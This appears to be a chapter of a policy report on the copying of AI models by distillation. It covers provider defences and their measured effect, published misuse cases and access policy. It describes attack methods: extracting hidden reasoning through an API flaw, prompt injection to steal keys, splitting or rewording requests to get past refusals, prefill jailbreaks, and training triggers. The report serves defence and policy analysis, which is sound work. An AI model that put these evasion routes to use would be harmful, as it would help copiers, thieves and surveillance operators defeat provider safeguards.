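Copiers now also collect worked solutions and records of tool use, which teach a student model more than final answers do. If the teacher model multiplies 17 by 24, a student trained only on the answer, 408, learns one fact, while a student trained on "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408" learns steps it can use on other numbers, because training makes each step more probable given the ones before it. Records of tool use similarly show which file a coding agent opened, which test failed, and what the agent tried next.

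A copier can also use the teacher model as the grader in reinforcement learning, which can improve the student model's own attempts without making it imitate the teacher's prose.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tested how much more a student model learns when its training data includes the original model's reasoning. Anthropic trained students on records from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's results, students scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries of it, a difference of about 43 tasks. The students trained on summaries were still capable at programming, but the report doesn't give their scores before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries taught them.

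OpenAI ran a similar comparison with security work, described in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The company trained two student models from the same base model, one on exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The student trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

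| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

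Anthropic says the labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything.

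Anthropic next accused Alibaba. Uren (2026), in a security newsletter, reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of this kind. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. A news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven China-based labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

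In the same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies state that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The routes included developer APIs, cloud platforms, resellers that hide who the user is, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers.

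On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a campaign with a narrower aim. The attackers tried to get the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, the internal record of how a model worked through a task. OpenAI returns this record to customers only in encrypted form. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the attackers exploited a flaw in how the service handled these records across conversations. This let them get a model to reproduce the contents as readable text without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

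OpenAI saw the first activity at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A limit on queries per account would have done little to slow an attack spread across so many accounts.

### The replies and the evidence for attribution

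None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government answered the American allegations on 9 September. Its Ministry of Commerce said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In May, Fudan University (2026) had also called the technique widely accepted. It is, and the American companies agree, but their complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use.

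Anthropic says it identified the three labs with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. These specific claims would be hard to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the data, so outsiders can't check the claims. It also competes with these labs and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep American limits on chip exports.

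OpenAI published less. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding more "for security reasons". It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users may not all have been working for Moonshot.

The government advisory contains errors or omissions that a reader can spot from public information. It says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 data for later versions, but not for the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without an account. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat each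 entry as established.

Some support comes from outside the companies and the government. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports on "Stolen Thoughts", a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, who found that an older model without the newest protections could expose hidden reasoning produced by a stronger one. The research implicated Moonshot and Z.AI, though The Stack wrote only that Moonshot "may have" found a way to take the reasoning. The paper is better evidence that the weakness existed than of who exploited it.

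### How much the copiers gained

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival model improved. Some of the traffic may have had nothing to do with training. The agencies report, for example, that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. Even the answers that a lab did train on may have added little to what its model could already do.

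Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power the copier has for training. The three labs in the February report differed greatly in the number of outputs they obtained. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 150 million tokens, no more than the largest data set in the 2023 experiments. That count alone doesn't show that DeepSeek benefited, though it may have, since some of its prompts had Claude grade answers.

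Directly measuring how much a model gained from copied data would require training it twice, with and without that data, which only the accused companies could do for their own models. The American companies' experiments with student models show that stolen reasoning would be valuable, but not how much of it any lab obtained and used. MiniMax's switch to the new Claude model shows that the company valued the data, but doesn't show that the data improved its models.

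The accusers nevertheless make strong claims about the effect. Anthropic says that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its February post gives no measurement of this. The executive summary of the government advisory refers to "significantly shorter" development times and lower training costs, also without figures. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. That question remains open because the public evidence is much stronger on the existence of large copying campaigns than on how far behind the labs would be without them.

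### Defences and their reported effect

Providers' main defence is to hide a model's reasoning and show customers only a summary. The July campaign and "Stolen Thoughts" showed that this isn't enough if someone can later get the model to reveal that reasoning. Providers have therefore also restricted what customers can do with hidden reasoning.

OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a customer edits that message. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that classifiers check the inputs a model sends to outside tools, since these might leak reasoning. Anthropic stops API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the conversation history on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Its older models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, which closes the kind of gap that "Stolen Thoughts" described.

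Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep sending such requests get lower usage limits and have to pay for blocked requests. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands a week, and tries to remove whole networks of accounts at once. These numbers show how much work the companies are doing but are weak evidence of its effect, because a proxy service can open new accounts.

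OpenAI and Anthropic have both published other figures that come closer to measuring the effect. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* appeared on 20 November 2026. O'Shei reports its main result, and DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports another. Anthropic's figure comes from its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026).

| What the company measured | Before | After |
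|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacks that extract reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% succeed on GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% succeed on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: attacks that extract reasoning from the current request | 22.9% succeed | 0.9% succeed |
| Anthropic: data harvested by distillers | – | Around 90% to 99% less |

OpenAI used six AI models as attackers in an internal test. Most reports quote the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, but an attacker can choose the easier target, which was an earlier request on GPT-6 Astra and is the current request on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the test's figures are success rates per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker needed about two attempts on the older model and needs about 110 on the newer one. By this measure, extraction has become about 60 times harder, rather than the 270 times that the two headline figures suggest. That is still a large improvement, provided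 that real attackers have no better methods than the six models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the July campaign. In the test, OpenAI's own attackers could still recover earlier reasoning from it more than half of the time.

Anthropic's figure describes real traffic, which is an advantage over a laboratory test, but the company calls the evidence "early". The figure also counts only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of these tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower. A lab that switched to collecting summaries and final answers would drop out of this count while still copying the model. So would a lab whose new accounts Anthropic hadn't recognised, since a provider can count only the extraction it detects.

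### Independent tests

Academic tests cover different defences from the ones the companies measured. In Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the researchers tried to recognise copying from the queries alone. A single query usually looks harmless, so their detector examines 1,500 at a time. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the batch with past traffic from ordinary users. If $k$ measures how similar two queries are, the difference between the batches is

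$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{new, new}} + \overline{k}_{\text{normal, normal}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{new, normal}}$$

Each bar stands for an average over pairs of queries. When both batches cover the same subjects in the same way, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. When the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, the result rises. The detector raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The table compares the detector with PRADA, an older method.

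| Share of copying queries in the batch | New detector raises an alarm | PRADA raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The new detector works well when the copier's queries make up at least a tenth of the batch. Proxy networks weaken it by mixing in other customers' requests. For a provider with 100 million ordinary requests a day, or about 67,000 batches, a false alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 200 false alarms daily. The test took its copying queries, such as medical questions and text based on Wikipedia, from published academic attacks. Programming tasks sent by a rival lab may look much more like paying customers' requests.

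Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences against six ways of copying a model through text access. Three detect suspicious queries, three alter the copied model's answers to make them less useful for training, and three plant a signal in the answers that the owner can later look for in a suspected copy. The last compares finished models for signs that one derives from the other.

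The defences worked better against some attacks than others. Copiers could also paraphrase the answers, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. This can weaken the planted signal, but it can also make the student worse and less like its teacher. The benchmark is independent of the AI companies, but its lead researcher also helped develop one of the ten defences in it, the detector described above.

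None of the ten defences in the benchmark hides the reasoning or closes accounts, so the benchmark can't confirm the companies' figures. Its tests were also much smaller than the real campaigns. The teacher models were open-weight, with about 70 billion parameters, and most comparisons used 1,000 queries. The most any comparison used was 10,000, while Anthropic attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax.

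The findings do bear on one recommendation from the American agencies, to subtly alter answers for suspected copiers. If the effect depends on how the copier trains the student, a provider can't know in advance whether the alteration will work. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

### What hidden reasoning costs customers

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read. O'Shei objects that people who run autonomous agents need the reasoning to trace what went wrong. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, although it isn't always a reliable account of why a model acted. Without it, someone might notice the problem only after the agent has deleted the wrong files. A summary may still contain the warning, but the customer can't check what the summary leaves out.

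The restrictions also affect developers who have no interest in the reasoning. Many programs shorten or correct a long conversation before sending it back to the model. On OpenAI's API, the model then loses its earlier reasoning and may have to work through the problem again. Anthropic's new rules required some customers to update their software.

Anthropic also loses money. It reports that it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, for example, each trillion would bring in between $8 million and $40 million. Anthropic acknowledges that the lost revenue gives providers a reason to do nothing, and that copiers can move to a less protected model if other companies don't adopt similar defences.

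Anthropic says the false-positive rate of its extraction classifiers is below 0.1%. A company that sends ten million requests a month could still have up to 10,000 of them wrongly blocked, and Anthropic charges for those too.

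## What access offenders have been seen to use

Spies, criminals and propagandists misuse models through ordinary accounts, as rival AI companies do. Providers publish some of the cases they find. These records are incomplete, but they help show whether real offenders have the access that attack papers assume.

Apart from the copying campaigns, Anthropic's September 2026 report describes 37 cases: ten of surveillance, nine influence operations, six of hacking, six involving conventional weapons, five of biological research and one of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which followed in October, together describe three more influence operations. The table sorts these 40 cases by the most demanding access that the reporting company describes.

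| Access described | Anthropic | OpenAI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, with no particular way around refusals | 22 | 3 | A Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 |
| Ordinary accounts, with requests reworded, retried or split up | 8 | 0 | A group in Yemen spread its work on missile guidance over many sessions |
| Stolen keys or resold accounts | 7 | 0 | A hacktivist worked for a month on other people's keys |
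| Fine-tuning service | 0 | 0 | – |
| Inputs computed with gradients | 0 | 0 | – |
| A language model on the offenders' own equipment, alongside Claude (also counted above) | 3 | 0 | A surveillance system in Mali |

Sorting the cases took some judgement. For example, when Claude marked claims as unverified, a Russian state-media operator told it to present them as confirmed. That case is in the first row but could be in the second. Anthropic also says that everyone in its surveillance cases tried to get around its controls, but it usually doesn't say how, so some of the 22 may have done more than the descriptions show.

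### Why many offenders needed no jailbreak

Much of the work was ordinary, such as translating, editing and building websites. One Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes, and it was hard to tell from any one request to Claude that the buyer aimed to evade European trade controls. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users who thought they were meeting humans. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product.

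Offenders who were refused usually tried something simple. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who then broke the project into pieces that looked like harmless web development. The safeguards caught these less consistently. The seller of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia agreed on milder wording with Claude and carried on. In China, a user asked again after Claude refused a request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

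The tests of universal jailbreaks described earlier check whether a single answer contains dangerous detail. Someone who splits up a task collects many harmless-looking answers and puts them together, so a model can pass such a test and still help build malware. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss this kind of misuse for the same reason.

Offenders mostly turned to other models when safeguards were strong. None of the 37 cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos models. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, but Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on two of its weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. A platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic does not serve automatically sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

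In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on weakening a virus in the family that includes smallpox, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it. Two projects on toxins also went largely unhindered because the classifiers target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm, so the five biology cases are evidence of how people evade access rules rather than of attempts to build weapons.

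Operations that use simple access can still have a large effect. In one of the two operations OpenAI described in October, Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation's reach at five on a six-level scale, higher than any other operation it had disrupted. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models for campaign material, though they did make some fake leaked documents with ChatGPT. Much of the front's published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

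### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Four of the six hacking cases involved the theft of API keys or login credentials for AI services. A key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer, and developers often leave keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Requests made with the key appear to the provider to come from the owner.

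The hacktivist in the table, a French speaker who targeted European political parties, built a scanner that searched public software packages for keys and checked whether they worked. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal use, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

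A stolen key gives no more technical access than any customer has. In Zhou and colleagues' six-class scheme of attackers, the thief is a query-only user. But the scheme sorts attackers by what they can see or change, so it doesn't capture the thief's advantage, which is the use of someone else's identity and budget. Identity checks at sign-up would not stop the thief, because the victim would pass them.

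One of these cases did depend on an attack familiar from research papers. A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection on an AI company's automated test system to obtain its keys for several providers' models. The attacker tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. The injection needed only a way to put text where the system would read it, without access to weights or log-probabilities.

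The dating-app company bought its access from resellers, as did people working in two of the biology cases. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The smallpox-family application came through a relay that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the relay, and banning such an account interrupts access for all its customers.

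People who buy access can also be victims. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Zhou and colleagues call this type of attacker an intermediary, who can read customers' data and substitute one model for another.

The people who stole keys were all criminals or hacktivists. State-linked operators more often hid their location. Three Iranian propaganda bodies registered using VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, but then revealed who they were by naming their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude.

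### Criminal markets and terrorist plots

*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024), a study of underground markets, examined 212 malicious applications built on language models. It identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts for getting past the safeguards of public APIs. Some of the applications used jailbreak prompts on hosted models, and others ran on uncensored models. The study describes the market in 2023, when the available models were much weaker. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an active trade in stolen keys and resold access but gives no comparable count of services.

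The most relevant record for terrorism is an incident tracker kept by Tech Against Terrorism, which also produced the benchmark that included stripped models. By July 2026 the tracker listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which offenders had used AI as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though this doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths or that the attacks would have failed without it.

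These totals show that people planning violence already use AI, and that no single company could have seen all the cases. They don't distinguish chat products from downloaded models, or show how many users had to get around a refusal. The tracker also contains little evidence of how terrorists use the open-weight models released in late 2026, because arrests and trials come months or years after the conduct.

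### What the records leave out

The 40 cases are far from a random sample of all misuse. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, so the six hacking cases are a small selection that the company chose. Even if the 40 cases were a random sample, finding no gradient attacks among them would be compatible with such attacks making up 7% of all misuse.

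The known cases probably over-represent careless offenders. Besides the Iranians who named their employers, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who posted evidence of their malware work in a Telegram channel. Some cases were found through outside tips. Journalists and researchers investigating the Wagner Group led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan one. An offender who splits tasks well, says nothing revealing and attracts no outside attention is less likely to be found.

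Providers may also keep quiet about a technique that still works, because describing a jailbreak in detail would give it to everyone. A report that describes no jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none was used. Commercial interests could also affect which cases providers publish. Anthropic, for example, concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it runs such programmes. The conclusion may be right, but outsiders can't check the cases behind it.

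How much a technique's absence means depends on whether the provider could have seen it:

- A jailbreak computed with gradients on an open model has to reach the closed model as text, and GCG's suffixes look odd enough to notice. Their absence is therefore some evidence that offenders rarely use them successfully, though automatic filters may block attempts that nobody writes up.
- Misuse of a fine-tuning service can appear only in the records of a company that offers one. Anthropic may no longer offer one, and all three OpenAI cases are influence operations, which have little need for fine-tuning. The zero in that row means very little.
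- A downloaded model sends nothing to its developer. If every terrorist group in the world used one, providers' reports would look the same as if none did.

Even on its own service, a provider may see only part of an operation. The virologists' platform used an arrangement in which prompts and answers are not stored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that offenders may use different models for different steps. The 2025 report of the same name describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

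Models that offenders run themselves are visible only when the same people also use a hosted one. This happened in three of the 37 cases. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan, and connected the software to a model on an internal network. A Russian team designed a swarm of attack drones with a small language model on board. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system uses local models to write a dossier on any phone number, so closing the consultant's account stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance.

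### Two explanations for simple tools

Sceptics can take this record to mean that research gives too much weight to sophisticated attacks. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique. AI let the offenders work faster and at a larger scale, and they got its help by asking, rewording their requests and opening more accounts. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin make a similar argument about terrorists in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026). They say terrorists have historically chosen technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and they expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do.

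Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, that offenders' preference for simple tools is a reason to worry more about downloadable models. An open-weight model with its refusals removed meets all four criteria, and whoever runs it has no account to lose and no provider reading the logs. The user doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, because other people have done it and put the result online.

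The offenders in Anthropic's report are some evidence against the second reading. They stole keys, paid resellers and came back after bans, which took effort and carried some risk. Many of them would have had little reason to do this if a stripped model on their own machines had served them as well. Hardware is one obstacle to running the largest open models, and smaller models, which run on much cheaper machines, do less. But this evidence is biased too, because people who were satisfied with a local model never appeared in Anthropic's records.

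The Malian system suggests that offenders can combine hosted and local models. Its developer used a strong hosted model for difficult, one-off engineering, and local models for the sensitive work that the intelligence service would repeat every day. If this split is common, hosted-model providers will mostly see such systems being built and very little of how they are used.

The two readings also concern different techniques, so both can be partly right. The sceptics have a stronger case on gradient attacks against closed models, because those attacks would leave traces on the provider's servers. Their case is much weaker for downloaded models, where we would expect a lack of reports whether or not offenders use them. Better evidence would have to come from sources such as seized computers, court files, or companies that host stripped models for others.

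A technique that is too difficult for offenders today may become easier. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents that carried out attacks largely on their own. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and free software such as PentAGI supplied much of what these attackers needed. Jailbreaks such as the reusable prefill for Kimi K3.1 Pro can spread in the same way.

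## What follows for interfaces, vetted access and release

A company that hosts its own model can respond when a jailbreak spreads, because every user has to go through the company's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of release on this advantage. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use without holding a copy. A developer who runs the model in the cloud can offer the tool without releasing the information, which is no longer possible once the weights are published.

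Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Controls on use limit who can use the model and for what purpose. They can be part of the model, like trained refusals, or part of the procedure, like an identity check. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by changing the model or building their own version of it. Jailbreaks defeat the controls on use directly, fine-tuning and refusal removal modify the model, and distillation reproduces it.

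Shevlane argued that publishing only some of the information about a model is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code needed to generate text. Users then found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Some of his suggestions now look weak. He proposed query quotas to limit copying, but a quota per account does little against a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. He also listed ways to protect downloaded models from fine-tuning, though he called local protection "an uphill struggle", and the later experiments on tamper-resistant training mostly support that view.

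### Interface features one by one

The table applies this reasoning to a highly capable closed model. The last two columns are recommendations.

| Feature | Attack it helps | Who needs it | Ordinary customers | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Guided jailbreak searches, recovery of the last layer | Robustness researchers, developers who need a confidence score | A few rounded values | Full values |
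| Logit bias | Recovery of the last layer, steering of answers | Developers who want to restrict the wording | A short list of forbidden tokens | Full feature |
| Prefilling | Universal jailbreaks | Developers who need a fixed format | Remove | Only for testing safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Removal of refusals | Businesses, alignment researchers | Less capable models only | Yes, with live filters |
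| Visible reasoning | Distillation | People who run agents, auditors | Summaries | Full record where the work requires it |

The case for removing **log-probabilities** altogether is weaker than recent practice suggests. They make automated searches for attacks more efficient, but people and helper models can jailbreak strong systems with text alone. Removing them also hurts research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, found them particularly important for work on robustness, and two standard measures of a language model's performance can't be computed without them.

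Rounding is a reasonable compromise, although it protects the model's weights better than it protects its refusals. If an API rounds to the nearest tenth, an attacker whose loss falls from 23 to 1 still sees nearly all of that progress, while someone reconstructing the last layer needs much finer differences. But a caller who can also set a logit bias can recover the lost precision by raising the bias in tiny steps until the rounded value changes. An API that returns rounded values should therefore not also let callers set a logit bias.

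**Logit bias** is the first feature to remove if the aim is to protect the weights, because the 2024 attacks on the last layer don't work without it. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which is enough for a developer who wants to keep a swear word out of the answers. But a caller could also forbid the words that usually begin refusals, so the list should be short and a classifier should still check the answer.

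Removing **prefilling** is the easiest decision. A single short prefill worked on nearly every harmful request to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and developers who want a fixed format can get it in other ways, such as a template enforced by the provider's software. Companies that host open-weight models for the public could drop prefilling too. This wouldn't affect people who run the weights themselves, but it would affect attackers who lack the hardware to do so.

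**Fine-tuning** has no such replacement. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers that Bucknall and Trager examined used it. Shevlane imagined customers modifying a model remotely, with the developer vetting each change. The experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that vetting the data and testing the tuned model aren't enough, because a model can behave well until its input contains a secret trigger. Filters on live answers are therefore essential. Most businesses that want a house style would lose little by tuning a smaller model, so a provider can limit tuning of its best model to customers it knows. It should also report the training loss only as an average over several examples, to prevent the leak that Labunets and colleagues exploited.

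**Visible reasoning** is the hardest case, because rivals and honest customers both want to see it. A provider could keep the full record of each run for 30 days and release it if that run goes wrong. One failed run would teach a rival very little. But even a limit of 100 runs per account would have let the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report collect 2.4 million records, so the offer only makes sense for organisations whose identity the provider has checked.

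None of the 40 misuse cases in the previous section depended on any of these five features, as far as the published descriptions show. Restricting the features would mainly hinder copiers and skilled attackers. Providers need to monitor accounts and look at whole projects instead of single messages to counter people who reword requests or use stolen keys.

### What outside researchers and auditors lose

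To learn how much access safety research needs, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers in April 2023. They started with publications from five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited those publications. They recorded the kind of access each paper used, then interviewed 12 researchers.

Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied only models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18 papers, of which ten used open models and five used an API. The sample exaggerates industry's share because of where the search began, but it still shows that the two groups worked differently. Five of the 15 evaluation papers relied on an API alone, while none of the 19 alignment papers did.

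Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they didn't know enough about the models they were studying. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had received no such training.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build a separate research API with five features:

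- information about each model's size, data and training
- logits and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available, so that others can repeat an experiment
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Commercial APIs have since moved away from offering logits, fine-tuning and old versions. Open-weight models have become much better, so researchers can now study many general questions without a closed provider's help. But they can't learn from an experiment on Kimi whether the safeguards on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra work.

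*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries may miss rare failures and will struggle to explain those they find. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can run stronger attacks, examine what happens inside the model, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. The paper also argues for giving auditors access to documents, code and training data.

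The model with a secret trigger supports their argument, because an auditor limited to queries could have approved it, while one who had seen the training file would have had a good chance of spotting the trigger. However, gradients may be the least urgent item on the list, because text-based attacks have broken most defences without them. An auditor would probably gain more from the training records, the ability to fine-tune and a version of the model without safeguards.

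Deep access creates a risk that weights or methods will leak. Bucknall and Trager propose giving each researcher the least access the project needs and reserving more sensitive kinds for people who have earned trust and signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers could also send their code to the provider, which would run it on the model and return only the results. An independent board could decide who gets access, since a company has an interest in turning away its critics.

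Some evaluators can now do much more than query a model. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This provides much of what Casper and co-authors asked for, but Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

Researchers without such an invitation are in a weaker position. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find. Trying to elicit harmful answers also breaks providers' usage policies, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report security flaws often excludes jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he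 has both direct experience of the problem and an interest in better terms. A written promise not to ban or sue registered testers would put little burden on a provider and would not require it to reveal anything about the model.

### Who gets vetted access

The vetted programmes of 2026 are mainly for people who defend software. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. It also announced places for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before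 they got access.

Anthropic has since opened verification programmes that others can apply to. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one for security teams and another for life scientists. Applicants to the cyber programme describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. This is weaker evidence than an inspection because it relies on the applicant's own statement. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for the Defense tier.

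Anthropic checks identity through a company called Persona. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply business details such as their legal name. Enrolled customers generally have to let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring, but Anthropic exempts some who already had an agreement against retention.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. Its Blue and Red tiers, introduced in the first section, differ in which models they unlock, according to OpenAI's help pages.

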